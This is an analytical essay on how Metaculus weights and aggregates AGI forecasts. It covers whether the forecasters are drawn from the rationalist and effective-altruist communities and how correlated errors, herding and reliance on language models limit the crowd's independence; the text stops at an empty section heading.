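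A few dozen people can move the date a long way. Suppose the newest 55 forecasters give AGI before 2030 an average probability of 70%, and everyone else averages 30%. With Metaculus's weights, the combined probability is 50%, so the published median is the start of 2030. If all forecasts counted equally, the probability would be 31% and the median would be later. According to Metaculus, roughly √*N* new or updated forecasts are enough to change the Community Prediction substantially. For a crowd of 1,700, that is 41 people, who would have about 40% of the weight.

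No single account can do this, because in this example one forecast can't have more than 1.2% of the total weight, about 21 times an equal share. Forecasters can keep their weight near that maximum by returning often, even if they haven't changed their mind, because Metaculus lets them "reaffirm" a forecast by entering the same one again.

Heavy contributors may therefore have more influence than their share of forecasters would imply, if they also update their AGI forecasts more often. In the extreme case where 200 regulars had all updated more recently than anyone else, they would be 12% of the 1,700 forecasters and have 92% of the weight. But people also join the question after a major AI announcement, and those newcomers start with the highest weights. The 55 most recent forecasts could come mostly from regulars, mostly from newcomers or from a mixture. Outsiders can't tell from the question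 page because Metaculus doesn't publish individual forecasts, although it shares them with some researchers.

The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age. On a busy day, a morning forecast could lose half its weight by evening. The newest forecast on a neglected question might be months old and still count the most. A sudden change in the forecast date of AGI may mean that hundreds of people have changed their minds, or only that a few dozen people with different views have submitted forecasts.

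### Whether other formulas do better

At the time of Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016), the published figure was a plain median, not yet weighted by recency. Even then, only a small fraction of users had a better average Brier score than the crowd on the same questions.

A good argument for recency weights is that forecasts go out of date. Someone who forecast an election in January couldn't know about a scandal in June, but a plain median would still count their forecast equally. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* reports a Brier score of 0.134 for an unweighted median on 899 Metaculus questions. In a separate forum comparison on 856 questions, the recency-weighted median scored 0.121. A lower score is better, so the difference is in the expected direction, but the weights may not explain all of it because the questions weren't the same.

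The benefit of giving better forecasters more weight looks smaller. The Metaculus Prediction, which did this and also pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, barely beat the Community Prediction on questions that resolved in 2021. A comment on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives a somewhat larger gap, with average scores of 0.122 and 0.127 over the whole life of all questions. It adds that the difference could be significant in some categories, including AI. A critic who recalculated the scores in several ways found nothing close to the 24% advantage on binary questions that another writer had credited to the Metaculus Prediction.

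The kind of average may matter about as much. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and forecasts can be combined by averaging the logarithms of their odds. Without recency weights, this method scored 0.130 in *Principled extremizing*, compared with 0.134 for the median. With recency weights, it scored 0.116 in the forum comparison, compared with 0.121. These gains of 0.004 and 0.005 are about as large as the biggest advantage reported here for the Metaculus Prediction over all questions, and the method doesn't use forecasters' past records.

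Metaculus now keeps the Metaculus Prediction only as a historical record, so forecasters' track records no longer affect the AGI dates it publishes. A Pro Forecaster and a new user get the same weight if they forecast at the same time.

Recency weights are harder to judge for AGI than for elections, because no question about the date of AGI has resolved. Forecasts from before the rapid progress of 2026 are probably out of date, so it makes sense to discount them. But the formula gives a new forecast the same weight whether the forecaster has just read an exciting headline or spent a month on the evidence. It also discounts a careful forecast that its author still believes but hasn't reaffirmed.

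### Lapsed forecasts and bots

Withdrawn and expired forecasts don't count in the current Community Prediction, but they remain in the historical graph for the period when they were active. Users receive an email before a forecast expires and can change the default expiry period in their settings. The expiry rule probably has very little effect on the published date for the AGI questions, because the oldest forecasts lose almost all their weight long before they expire. It matters more on questions with few forecasters, where an old forecast can still have a noticeable share of the weight.

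Bots don't count toward the published forecast by default either, and if someone includes them, the question's sidebar shows this. They do appear on tournament leaderboards alongside people. According to de Neufville, they held five of the top ten places in the site's summer tournament in August 2026. An account can therefore rank high on a leaderboard without influencing the published forecast.

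There are enough bots for this rule to matter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) covers a separate tournament with 274 of them. The ten best nearly matched a team of ten Pro Forecasters, losing by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points per question, but a team of all 274 lost by about 12 points. If all 274 joined the AGI question and Metaculus counted them like people, they could easily keep their forecasts more recent than those of 1,700 human forecasters, because software can update a forecast every hour. They would then have 96% of the weight.

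## Links with the rationalist and effective-altruist communities

A few dozen recent forecasts can shift the AGI date that Metaculus publishes, so it matters whether the forecasters come from the same communities. The rationalist community is made up of readers and writers around LessWrong, a forum about reasoning that discusses AI at length, and Astral Codex Ten (ACX), a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. The effective-altruist (EA) community overlaps with it and has its own forum. Many people in both communities have worried about advanced AI for years. Given the same evidence, a crowd drawn mostly from them might expect AGI sooner than other people would, or fear it more.

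Metaculus has ties to both the rationalist and effective-altruist communities. Its founders' and funders' ties are the easiest to document, but they are the least informative about its forecasters.

### Founders and staff

The closest personal tie to AI safety is Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded both Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). A workshop by the two organisations produced a set of forecasts on AI risk and policy, published in May 2023 and included in a list of posts about Metaculus on the EA Forum. In 2022 Metaculus worked with the physicist Max Tegmark, another co-founder of FLI, and his team at the news site Improve the News to embed Metaculus forecasts in more than 800 articles, according to a year-end letter by Gaia Dempsey, the chief executive of Metaculus at the time.

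Some of the staff probably also came from the EA community. Aguirre advertised jobs at Metaculus on the EA Forum in December 2020, and the company posted more vacancies there in 2022, including some for a new AI forecasting team, and again in 2025. Dempsey writes that the headcount doubled in 2022. But the advertisements don't show who was hired, and a software engineer could apply without sharing the views of the forum's users.

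Founders and staff decide what the site builds, write many of its questions and judge the outcomes, but they have no special say in the Community Prediction. If Aguirre forecast on the general AI question, he would be one of about 1,900 people. Knowing who founded Metaculus is little help in guessing who forecasts there, because people the founders don't know have been joining for eleven years.

### Grants

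Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with effective altruism, had given Metaculus $5.6 million by August 2022, according to the EA Forum. EA Funds, which distributes donations to EA causes, had given over $300,000.

Open Philanthropy's grants database lists five awards to Metaculus totaling $11,882,400, more than double the $5.6 million from the first two. Those were $5.5 million to develop the platform and a $100,000 contract for forecasts about machine learning. Two more platform grants followed, of $3 million in April 2023 and $2.75 million in April 2024. The fifth award, of $532,400, pays for tournaments that compare people with large language models. The database files this award under risks from advanced AI and the other four under forecasting.

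Another grant came in 2022 from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November. The grant paid for a tournament that used data from the website Our World in Data to ask about trends over the next hundred years.

The main source of this money, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), announced in February 2026 that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI and forecasting told applicants to expect fewer grants than originally announced. The fund closed on 30 March, although Coefficient Giving still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Any further grants it makes to Metaculus may therefore come from people whose main interest is AI.

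Funders can influence which subjects Metaculus works on. In *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024), Open Philanthropy says it aims to improve forecasts in areas where it works, such as AI and biosecurity. A grant seems less likely to change the probabilities that volunteers enter, partly because very little of the money reaches them. The 13 tournaments that Metaculus launched in 2022 offered a total of $77,500 in prizes, equal to about 1.4% of that year's platform grant. Many forecasters may not know who pays for the site, and those who do have no financial reason to please the funder, since prizes depend on accuracy.

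### Recruitment

Advertising influences who forecasts on Metaculus more directly, because it affects who hears about the site. Every year Metaculus runs a prediction contest with Astral Codex Ten. Metaculus (2025) reported that the 2025 contest had attracted over 3,000 forecasters by early February, double the previous year's turnout. That is a large number for the site. Two years earlier, its report on the Our World in Data tournament had put the full community at "over 2,000 forecasters", presumably counting only active ones.

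Metaculus also advertises heavily on the EA Forum. One staff member made more than fifty of the posts on the forum's list between October 2021 and December 2025. Many announced tournaments on subjects such as influenza or the climate, and others announced new features or prizes. Similar news appears on LessWrong, where Wilson posted the results of the summer 2026 bot tournament on 1 December.

The 3,000 contest forecasters weren't necessarily all rationalists, or even all readers of the blog, since existing Metaculus users could enter too. And many of the blog's readers don't consider themselves rationalists. Around the start of 2025, just as the contest was running, about 5,500 readers answered a survey that asked whether they identified with each community:

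| Identifies as | Yes | "Sorta" | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Less Wronger" or rationalist | 13% | 44% | 44% |
| Effective altruist | 12% | 33% | 55% |

If the contest forecasters resembled these readers, about 380 of the 3,000 would have called themselves rationalists outright, and another 1,300 or so would have said "sorta". The contest may well have attracted the more committed readers, because forecasting is popular among rationalists. The size of the overlap depends heavily on whether one counts everyone who reads a rationalist blog, people who partly identify with the movement, or only those who fully do.

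Many more people have come from elsewhere. The Bridgewater contest of February 2025 drew 17,000 registrations, more than ten times the previous year's count and over five times the ACX turnout. It offered $25,000 in prizes and a chance of a job at Bridgewater, and had a separate leaderboard for undergraduates. The thousands of Brazilians who joined around then may well have heard of Metaculus through its Portuguese-language tournament. Metaculus developed that tournament with a technology journalist in Rio de Janeiro, and Brazilian newspapers covered it.

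Metaculus has kept recruiting outside the two communities. With RAND, an American policy research organisation, it ran a challenge that offered university students up to $1,600 each for good comments. In its autumn 2026 tournament, Metaculus (2026) had the crowd compete against Kiko Llaneras, a journalist at the Spanish newspaper *El País*, and promised to add $2,500 to the prizes if the Community Prediction beat him.

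It is less clear how much these newcomers have changed the AI forecasts. Metaculus published the Bridgewater figure within days of the contest's launch, so it measures sign-ups and not how many people stayed. Only about 1,900 people had forecast on the question about the first general AI system by December 2026, so at least about 15,000 of the 17,000 Bridgewater registrants, or almost nine in ten, can't have answered it. For the same reason, at least 1,100 of the 3,000 forecasters in the ACX contest can't have answered it.

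But even if only 2% of the Bridgewater registrants had gone on to forecast on general AI, that would be 340 people, or 18% of the 1,900. They would also have forecast more recently than those who answered in the question's early years and then left, so their forecasts would carry more weight in the Community Prediction.

### Measuring the overlap

Many rationalists could use Metaculus without making up most of its forecasters. The percentage of rationalists who forecast on Metaculus and the percentage of Metaculus forecasters who are rationalists both count the people who belong to both groups, but the first divides by the number of rationalists and the second by the number of forecasters.

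The organiser of LessWrong's 2022 census warned readers about this mistake, the "confusion of the inverse", in *2022 Survey Results*. The census itself provides an example. Of its respondents, 88 (48%) said they had also taken that year's ACX survey, but those 88 were only 1.2% of the ACX survey's 7,341 respondents. Someone who knew only the first figure might have guessed that the two surveys reached much the same people.

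An invented example shows how this could work on Metaculus. Of 5,000 rationalists, 3,000 have forecast on the site, as have 12,000 people with no connection to the community. The rationalists are much more interested in AI, so 30% of their forecasters answer the AGI question, compared with 5% of the others. A contest then brings in 17,000 more outsiders, and 1% of them answer the question.

| | Rationalists | Others | Rationalist share |
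|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters, before the contest | 3,000 | 12,000 | 20% |
| All forecasters, after the contest | 3,000 | 29,000 | 9% |
| AGI question, before the contest | 900 | 600 | 60% |
| AGI question, after the contest | 900 | 770 | 54% |

In this imaginary example, 60% of rationalists have forecast on Metaculus throughout. They are a small minority of the site's forecasters but a majority of those on the AGI question. The contest more than halves their share of the site but hardly changes their share of the AGI forecast. A critic who cited their 54% share of the AGI question and a defender who cited their 9% share of the site would both be right. On the real site, the share that matters is their share of the forecasters on each AI question.

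LessWrong's 2024 census asked whether people considered themselves members of various communities, including "forecasting". Of the 262 who answered, 11% said yes, 27% said "sorta" and 62% said no. So even among people keen enough to fill in the census, most didn't see themselves as part of the forecasting community. This is only a rough guide to Metaculus use, since someone can make a few forecasts a year without identifying with the community, and a keen forecaster might prefer a rival site.

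More importantly, the census measures what share of LessWrong respondents are forecasters, but judging the AI forecasts requires knowing what share of forecasters are rationalists. A more thorough survey of LessWrong wouldn't show this. Metaculus would have to ask its own forecasters whether they are rationalists and report the answers of those who had forecast on AGI.

Metaculus could publish survey data about its forecasters, as the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX) does about its readers. *ACX Survey Results 2024* reports 5,981 respondents and offers a public file of answers from the 5,500 who agreed to share them. Scott Alexander removed some questions and grouped ages by decade to protect respondents' privacy. A similar file from Metaculus, with a question about community membership, would let outsiders calculate the overlap with these communities and check whether rationalists gave earlier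 dates for AI milestones than other forecasters.

### Choice of questions

People from both communities have helped choose Metaculus' questions. Metaculus' *Leaderboards* page advertised the 2025 ACX contest with questions "curated by Scott Alexander". According to *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, ACX readers suggested all the questions for the 2026 contest, and ten readers won between $150 and $700 for the best suggestions.

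Several series on AI have similar origins. The EA Forum list includes a tournament on Chinese AI chips, meant to support research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and a series on the future of AI based on research questions from the consultancy Arb. In June 2025 Metaculus invited forecasts on *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress that Alexander co-wrote.

The Our World in Data tournament is the best-documented example of a funder taking part. Metaculus worked with Our World in Data and the project's funders to choose the 30 statistics to forecast. The criteria included good historical data and "relevance to EA and longtermist research". Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. The final list included the computing power used to train AI systems and the number of chickens slaughtered for meat, which are typical EA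 concerns, but also homicide rates and trust in government.

The list of questions on Metaculus is good evidence of what the site and its partners find important, but poor evidence of what forecasters believe. People worried about AI may be the most likely to ask whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, yet the crowd's forecast was 1%. A sceptic can enter 0.1% on the same question and gain points if it resolves No.

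The choice of questions can affect the forecasts indirectly, because a site with hundreds of questions about AI will attract people who think AI is important. The choice matters even more when Metaculus combines several questions into one figure, as it did in early 2025 when it introduced an index of how ready the world is for AGI. Somebody has to decide which questions belong in such an index, how much weight each gets and whether a higher forecast means more readiness or less, so two people who agree on every forecast could still disagree about the total.

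In the same tournament report, Metaculus described its forecasters' outlook more directly. It wrote that its community frequently considers existential risks and a possible "singularity", a point at which technological change becomes explosive. Traditional sources often ignore these possibilities, it said, so most forecasts from other sources are more conservative. This sounds a lot like the outlook of the two communities, and it comes from a company that reads its users' comments every day. But the report concerned a project with a longtermist funder, and the public questions averaged only 19 forecasters each, about 1% of the number on the AGI question.

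### Leading users

Some prominent Metaculus users belong to these communities. Eli Lifland is another co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Metaculus asked its users to assess. In *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* (2021), posted on the EA Forum, he wrote that he had been forecasting at least semi-actively on Metaculus since March 2020. In February 2022 he announced prizes on the forum for people who wrote up their reasoning on selected Metaculus questions.

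Most leading users are harder to place because they use pseudonyms. de Neufville reproduced the top five of the summer 2026 tournament as it stood on 20 August, and three of them were bots. One of the two people, in third place, was Hippopotamus_bartholomeus. The same username appears among the winners of the 2026 ACX question prizes and in third place for accuracy in the RAND challenge, a policy contest with no obvious link to Astral Codex Ten. If this is one person, they evidently follow the blog closely enough to suggest questions, but that doesn't establish whether they consider themselves a rationalist or when they expect AGI.

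Collecting more examples like these would probably exaggerate the overlap, because a search for community ties finds forecasters who write on the EA Forum under their own names but misses those with no ties to either community. A fair count would have to start from a complete list of leading users and record the unknown cases as unknown. Even then, it would cover the people who do best in tournaments, who may not be the ones who update their AGI forecasts most often.

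Donations of prize money also suggest a link with effective altruism. According to FSO's *Metaculus Community Giving Report* (2025), users donated $21,966 of their winnings to EA-aligned funds and charities between January 2023 and August 2025. The ten most supported included the Against Malaria Foundation, the Humane League and the Long-Term Future Fund, which finances work on AI risk among other things. About 155 users gave, 61 of them anonymously, for an average of roughly $140 each.

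These donations are not strong evidence of EA sympathies, because Metaculus' *Donating Tournament Prizes* offers to pass winnings on only to a list of "effective altruism-aligned" organisations and funds. A winner who preferred another charity, such as a local food bank, would have had to take the cash and donate it privately, and wouldn't appear in the report. The total is also small compared with the prizes on offer. In June 2024 Metaculus advertised $120,000 for a single series of bot tournaments, more than five times what users donated in 32 months. At least some winners like EA charities enough to give them their prize money, but the report doesn't include the number of winners who kept theirs.

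## Whether the forecasters judge independently

How much the forecasters know collectively depends partly on whether their errors cancel out or fall in the same direction. Counting the rationalists and effective altruists among them isn't enough to determine this, because people from the same community can disagree about AI, and strangers who read the same report can make the same mistake.

### What averaging can and can't remove

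Suppose three forecasters predict that AGI will arrive in 2030, 2034 and 2041, and it arrives in 2036. Their average, 2035, is one year early, which is closer than any of the individual forecasts. If all three had also trusted an overly optimistic report that made each forecast four years earlier, they would have said 2026, 2030 and 2037, for an average of 2031. Averaging would not remove this shared error, even with three thousand forecasters who all trusted the report.

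A simple model shows how much this matters. Let every forecaster's error average zero over many questions and have the same variance, *σ*², which is the average squared error. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. To get the variance of the average of *n* errors, one adds up the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances and divides by *n*²:

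(*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρσ*²) / *n*² = (*σ*² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The average of *m* forecasters with unrelated errors has a variance of *σ*² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the real crowd is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

However large the crowd gets, *m* never exceeds 1/*ρ*. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. The table applies the formula to three crowd sizes, using illustrative values of *ρ* rather than measurements from Metaculus.

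| Forecasters | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.01 | *ρ* = 0.05 | *ρ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 17 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 168 (extinction question) | 168 | 63 | 18 | 3.3 |
| 1,700 (first general AI system) | 1,700 | 94 | 20 | 3.3 |

At a correlation of 0.05, the 1,700 forecasters are equivalent to about 20 independent ones, hardly more than the 168 who answered the extinction question would be. At 0.3, they are equivalent to about three. Recency weights make little further difference. Even if they reduce the 1,700 forecasts to the equivalent of 160 equally weighted ones, the 20 at a correlation of 0.05 falls only to 18.

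Even a small shared error can produce a correlation of 0.05 between forecasters' errors. If each error is the sum of a part that everyone shares and a part of the forecaster's own, *ρ* is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part. For example, when individual forecasters are typically off by five years, a shared error of about 13 months gives a correlation of 0.05 (√0.05 × 5 years ≈ 1.1 years).

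*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives a more extreme example, with twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their verdicts cuts the random noise to 29% of one judge's but reduces the bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would, so the panel is much steadier than a single judge but almost as biased. A large crowd's forecast can likewise hold steady for months and still be wrong.

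The effective number doesn't measure accuracy, though, and it can fall without making the crowd's average less accurate. Suppose the 1,700 forecasters are typically five years off, with a correlation of 0.05. They then all read the same good report, which reduces their typical error to two years but raises the correlation to 0.3. They are now equivalent to three independent forecasters instead of 20, but the typical error of their average is still about 1.1 years.

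A crowd can beat its typical member even when its members' judgments are heavily correlated. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) calls a crowd wise if its combined judgment has a lower expected squared error than that of a member picked at random. If members' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of a large crowd has only about 30% of a single member's expected squared error, so it easily meets this definition. Evidence that the crowd usually beats individuals is therefore weak evidence that it contains hundreds of separate judgments.

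Wide disagreement doesn't establish accuracy either. For any set of forecasts, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their forecasts. With the original three dates above, that is 21.7 − 20.7 = 1. Greater diversity doesn't necessarily reduce the crowd's error, because a more scattered crowd usually has larger individual errors too. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) found that greater diversity among professional economists' forecasts was associated with larger errors by the crowd. The crowd beat most of its members in fewer than 70% of cases.

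The formula is for a plain average, but Metaculus publishes a median. If an error shifts every forecast by the same amount, the median and the average both shift by that amount. If it affects only some forecasters, the median and the average can shift by very different amounts. Suppose AGI arrives in 2060. Most forecasters name dates scattered around 2060, with a standard deviation of five years, while the rest have read a persuasive essay and name dates scattered around 2030, with the same standard deviation.

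| Share who trusted the essay | Average date | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2051 | 2057 |
| 60% | 2042 | 2035 |

A mistaken minority usually moves the median only a little, but a mistaken majority can pull it almost all the way to the wrong answer. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) makes a similar point about votes. It derives the same effective number, then shows that this number doesn't determine how a majority verdict responds, because the response depends on how the linked votes carry the count past half. On Metaculus, a majority means more than half of the weight, so a few dozen recent forecasters who had all read the same essay could be enough to form one.

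### Seeing the crowd's answer

Metaculus forecasters can influence each other most directly through the Community Prediction. Lehmann describes how forecasters can see the median and quartiles of other people's forecasts, so they know both the crowd's answer and how unusual their own would be. Someone who privately thinks AGI will arrive in 2045 may well enter 2038 after seeing that the median is 2030.

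The scoring system also gave people a reason to copy the community median. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) reports that one of its authors, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thinks a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the median on every question "with no thought". Such users would also make the median "sticky", or slow to change, because people who copy to save effort seldom come back to update. The paper concedes that copying is unlikely to keep people entertained if they collect points mainly for personal satisfaction.

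The newer scores still reward copying the Community Prediction, because it beats most forecasters. Metaculus has considered accuracy measures that exclude forecasts equal or close to it. Scores matter less on the AGI questions, but people may still defer to the crowd there because they have no better idea.

Deferring to the crowd sometimes improves a forecast. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that a crowd whose first estimates are already centred on the truth cannot gain from influence. If the first estimates are off-centre, people who revise towards a well-informed minority can improve the result. A newcomer who has read one alarming headline probably improves the AGI forecast by moving towards the crowd, but a chip engineer with unusual knowledge probably makes it worse, because the crowd loses what only the engineer knew.

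### What the hidden period prevents

Metaculus tries to get independent first answers by hiding the Community Prediction when a question opens. The hidden period varies in length, and the FAQ describes it only as lasting "for a while". It is longer for many questions in the Metaculus Quarterly Cup, to help identify and reward exceptional forecasters.

Waiting for the Community Prediction to be revealed can lower a forecaster's score in tournaments. Metaculus explains that a user's "coverage" is the share of a question's lifetime during which they have a forecast standing, and that the period before the reveal can count for extra. If that period counts for 50% of the coverage, someone who waits can get at most half, even if it lasted only a day, and if it counts for 100%, they get none. Metaculus can also calculate a "spot score" from the forecasts standing at the reveal, so later copying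 doesn't affect that score.

These rules can stop early forecasters from copying the crowd's forecast on a new question, but forecasters can still read the same newspaper, check a prediction market on the same event or look up a nearly identical older Metaculus question. Somebody answering a new question about superintelligence can also see when the crowd expects AGI.

The hidden period also hardly affects the best-known AI forecasts. The question about human-machine parity opened in 2016, so its hidden period ended long ago. Old forecasts expire, so almost everyone counted in the published figure on a long-running question could have seen the crowd's answer before forecasting. Users can hide the Community Prediction in their settings, but they may still see the AGI date in the news.

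### Reading the same things

Forecasters who never look at the Community Prediction can still share errors through what they read. Metaculus supplies some of that reading. Its NewsMatch feature shows everyone the same selection of relevant articles on the question page. Metaculus also picks six top comments each week and emails the highlights to users. A comment's ranking depends 40% on upvotes, 40% on votes from readers who report that it changed their minds, and 20% on votes on the "key factors" it identifies.

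A persuasive comment can make forecasts both more accurate and more correlated. For example, if a comment points out that the resolution criteria require a robot to assemble a model car, dozens of people who had missed this may sensibly move their dates later. But a comment that misreads the criteria could move the same people in the wrong direction together. Votes on a comment measure whether readers found it useful or convincing, and when a question won't resolve for years, nobody can yet check whether the comment was right.

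Outside the site, AI forecasters draw on a fairly small set of scenarios (such as *AI 2027*), trend graphs and expert surveys. Two people can research the AGI question separately and still both extrapolate from the same graph of AI progress, in which case both will be wrong if the trend slows. Members of the rationalist and effective-altruist communities may be especially likely to have read the same things, but a graph that appears in newspapers can also influence forecasters outside those communities.

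### Evidence from crowd size

If Metaculus forecasters mostly repeated each other, adding more of them would hardly improve the forecast. Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, studied the effect of adding forecasters in its report *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* He took 626 resolved binary questions with horizons of less than a year and scored the Community Prediction a quarter of the way through each one, before late news could make the answer obvious.

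Each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a 0.012 lower Brier score. The 95% confidence interval ranged from a 0.026 improvement to a 0.002 worsening, so the data are also compatible with no effect. If the estimate is correct, a question with 128 forecasters would score 0.048 better than one with eight.

Popular questions may be easier, so Dillon also followed individual questions as people joined. On 163 questions that ended up with between 32 and 90 forecasters, the average Brier score was 0.236 with two forecasters, 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. Later forecasters may have had newer information, so these scores probably exaggerate the benefit of adding forecasters. Dillon concluded that accuracy improved slowly after about ten forecasters, and that a forecast from ten people deserved nearly as much confidence as one from 30.

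Independent forecasters would also produce this levelling-off, so it does not show that errors are correlated. In the formula for the variance of the average, the part that averaging reduces is (1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *n*, and ten forecasters remove 90% of it whatever the correlation *ρ* is. The correlation determines how much error remains after averaging many forecasts, but a Brier score also includes the unpredictability of the events.

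Nikos Bosse compared top forecasters with everyone else in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*. Scores again tended to be better on questions with more forecasters, but they improved in much the same way for groups fixed at the five or ten best forecasters. Bosse therefore suspected that question difficulty played a large role, although popular questions also had better forecasters to choose from. Only 27 of the 1,033 questions had at least 600 forecasters, so there is little evidence on very large crowds. A commenter on Bosse's post reported a correlation of only −0.08 between the number of forecasters and the Brier score.

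A reader of Dillon's study reached a similar conclusion by comparing samples of the same size from different questions. Popular questions still had better scores, but almost all of this difference disappeared when the reader left out questions with nearly certain answers. Accuracy still improved with sample size up to about 100 forecasters, compared with ten in Dillon's study.

None of these results shows that 1,700 forecasters are better than 170. Two explanations fit the results equally well. The forecasters' errors may be independent and the crowd may already be about as accurate as it can get, or the forecasters may share a large error that adding more people can't remove.

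### Evidence of herding

Dillon also looked for herding, in which later forecasters cluster around the existing median. Herding should make the median settle quickly and the middle half of the forecasts narrow as more people join.

As more people forecast on a question, the Community Prediction kept moving and the spread of forecasts did not narrow much. The Community Prediction moved by an average of 11.6 percentage points as a question went from two forecasters to four, then by 9.4, 7.2 and 7.4 points at the next three doublings. If forecasters judged independently and no news arrived, each move would be roughly 30% smaller than the one before, falling to about 4 points by the fourth doubling. The real moves shrank more slowly, presumably because forecasters were also reacting to news. The middle half of the forecasts spanned 19 points with two forecasters and between 20 and 23 points with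 four to 32.

The direction of one move in the median also didn't predict the direction of the next. If many people had stayed too close to the old median, news would probably have moved it several times in the same direction. Dillon concluded that there was little noticeable herding, or at least that it didn't increase with the number of forecasters.

The reader who compared samples found some signs of copying. Forecasters enter the exact median more often than expected, even after allowing for their strong preference for multiples of five. Bosse's analysis for the Metaculus Journal suggests that users' forecasts also get closer to the Community Prediction as they gain experience, though possibly with fewer exact copies. Bosse called this work exploratory and ran no statistical tests.

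Experienced users could be getting closer to the crowd's median forecast because they have learned to defer to it. But good forecasts of the same event tend to be close together, so these users could also be getting closer because they are forecasting better, and their distance from the median isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Dillon's tests can also miss errors that forecasters share before a question opens. If every forecaster read the same mistaken report beforehand and added 15 percentage points to their answer, the spread between them would stay the same, later forecasters wouldn't cluster any more than earlier ones, and the median would still move about. None of the tests would detect herding, but the forecast would be 15 points too high. The results are reasonable evidence against heavy copying on short-range questions, but they provide almost no evidence about errors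 that forecasters already shared.

### Asking the same language models

Advice from a language model can make forecasters more accurate, but if thousands of people get their advice from the same few models, they may also pick up the same mistakes. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with the help of an AI assistant. Some had an assistant designed to give good forecasting advice, and others had one designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both groups were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group, which used a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions.

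In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested how similar the errors of language models from different companies are. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a single probability on each of 568 resolved Metaculus questions, all of which had at least 20 human forecasters. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The error correlations for the three pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77.

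Some questions had resolved before the models' training ended, so the answers might have been in their training data. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were correct and extremely confident. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78. All three models also overestimated the probability of Yes, by an average of between 7 and 14 percentage points.

By the formula above, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro gives 1.3). At that correlation, asking a second chatbot would add very little, but the figure overstates how much the models have in common because their errors on each question are all calculated from the same outcome.

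Two people's errors can be strongly correlated even when their guesses are unrelated. For example, if half the questions resolve Yes and both people enter unrelated guesses close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, both will be far too low when the answer is Yes and far too high when it is No. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each person's guesses have a variance of only 0.01, so the errors correlate at 0.25 / 0.26 = 0.96.

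Spiro compares the 0.77 correlation with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but takes the human figures from earlier research and doesn't calculate them for the same questions. Metaculus forecasters might also have a high correlation if measured the same way. The models' shared lean towards Yes is better evidence of a common bias, at least when they answer without looking anything up.

Models also differ enough that combining them is useful. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) studied 113 binary questions from a 2025 Metaculus bot tournament and found that combinations get their strength from models that are individually accurate and have less correlated errors. A forecaster who consults several models may therefore benefit from choosing dissimilar ones.

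### Whether the models have influenced the crowd

Spiro tested whether the models' errors had spread to human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the last Community Prediction before 1 November with the first one after 1 February 2023. The forecasts tended to move towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20.

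This could have happened without anyone consulting a model, because people and models can both approach the truth as evidence builds up. Spiro therefore ran a regression that also included the distance from the earlier forecast to the actual outcome. In that regression, the crowd moved only 0.23 points towards the models for every 10 points between its earlier forecast and the models' answer. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.27 points away from the models to 0.73 points towards them, so the effect was not statistically significant.

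The study would have missed an effect of this size about three times out of four, since its statistical power was 23%. Spiro estimates that detecting it reliably would take about 500 questions. The spread of the Community Predictions across questions didn't change significantly either.

The timing is a bigger problem. The second forecast could date from as early as February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's launch. The three models that supplied the answers came out in 2024 or later, so nobody on Metaculus could have consulted them by then. At most, the test could detect the influence of an early chatbot whose errors happened to resemble those of the three models.

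Forecasters also have far more reason to trust the models now. In Spiro's data, the best of the three models had a Brier score of 0.161, compared with 0.084 for the Community Prediction, so a sensible forecaster would have ignored that model. By summer 2026, the ten best bots nearly matched a team of Pro Forecasters. So the lack of a detectable effect in early 2023 is poor evidence about how people forecast in December 2026.

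Spiro's final test compared the crowd's biases with the models' by subject. Before ChatGPT's release, the crowd overestimated the chance of Yes most in roughly the same subjects as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. After the release, the correlation was −0.28. Both figures are based on only five subjects, and the change was not statistically significant. Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from their training text. If so, a forecaster who asks a model for a second opinion may get an answer that repeats what people had already written, and the two will agree more often than they would if their judgments were independent.

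### Measuring independence on AI questions

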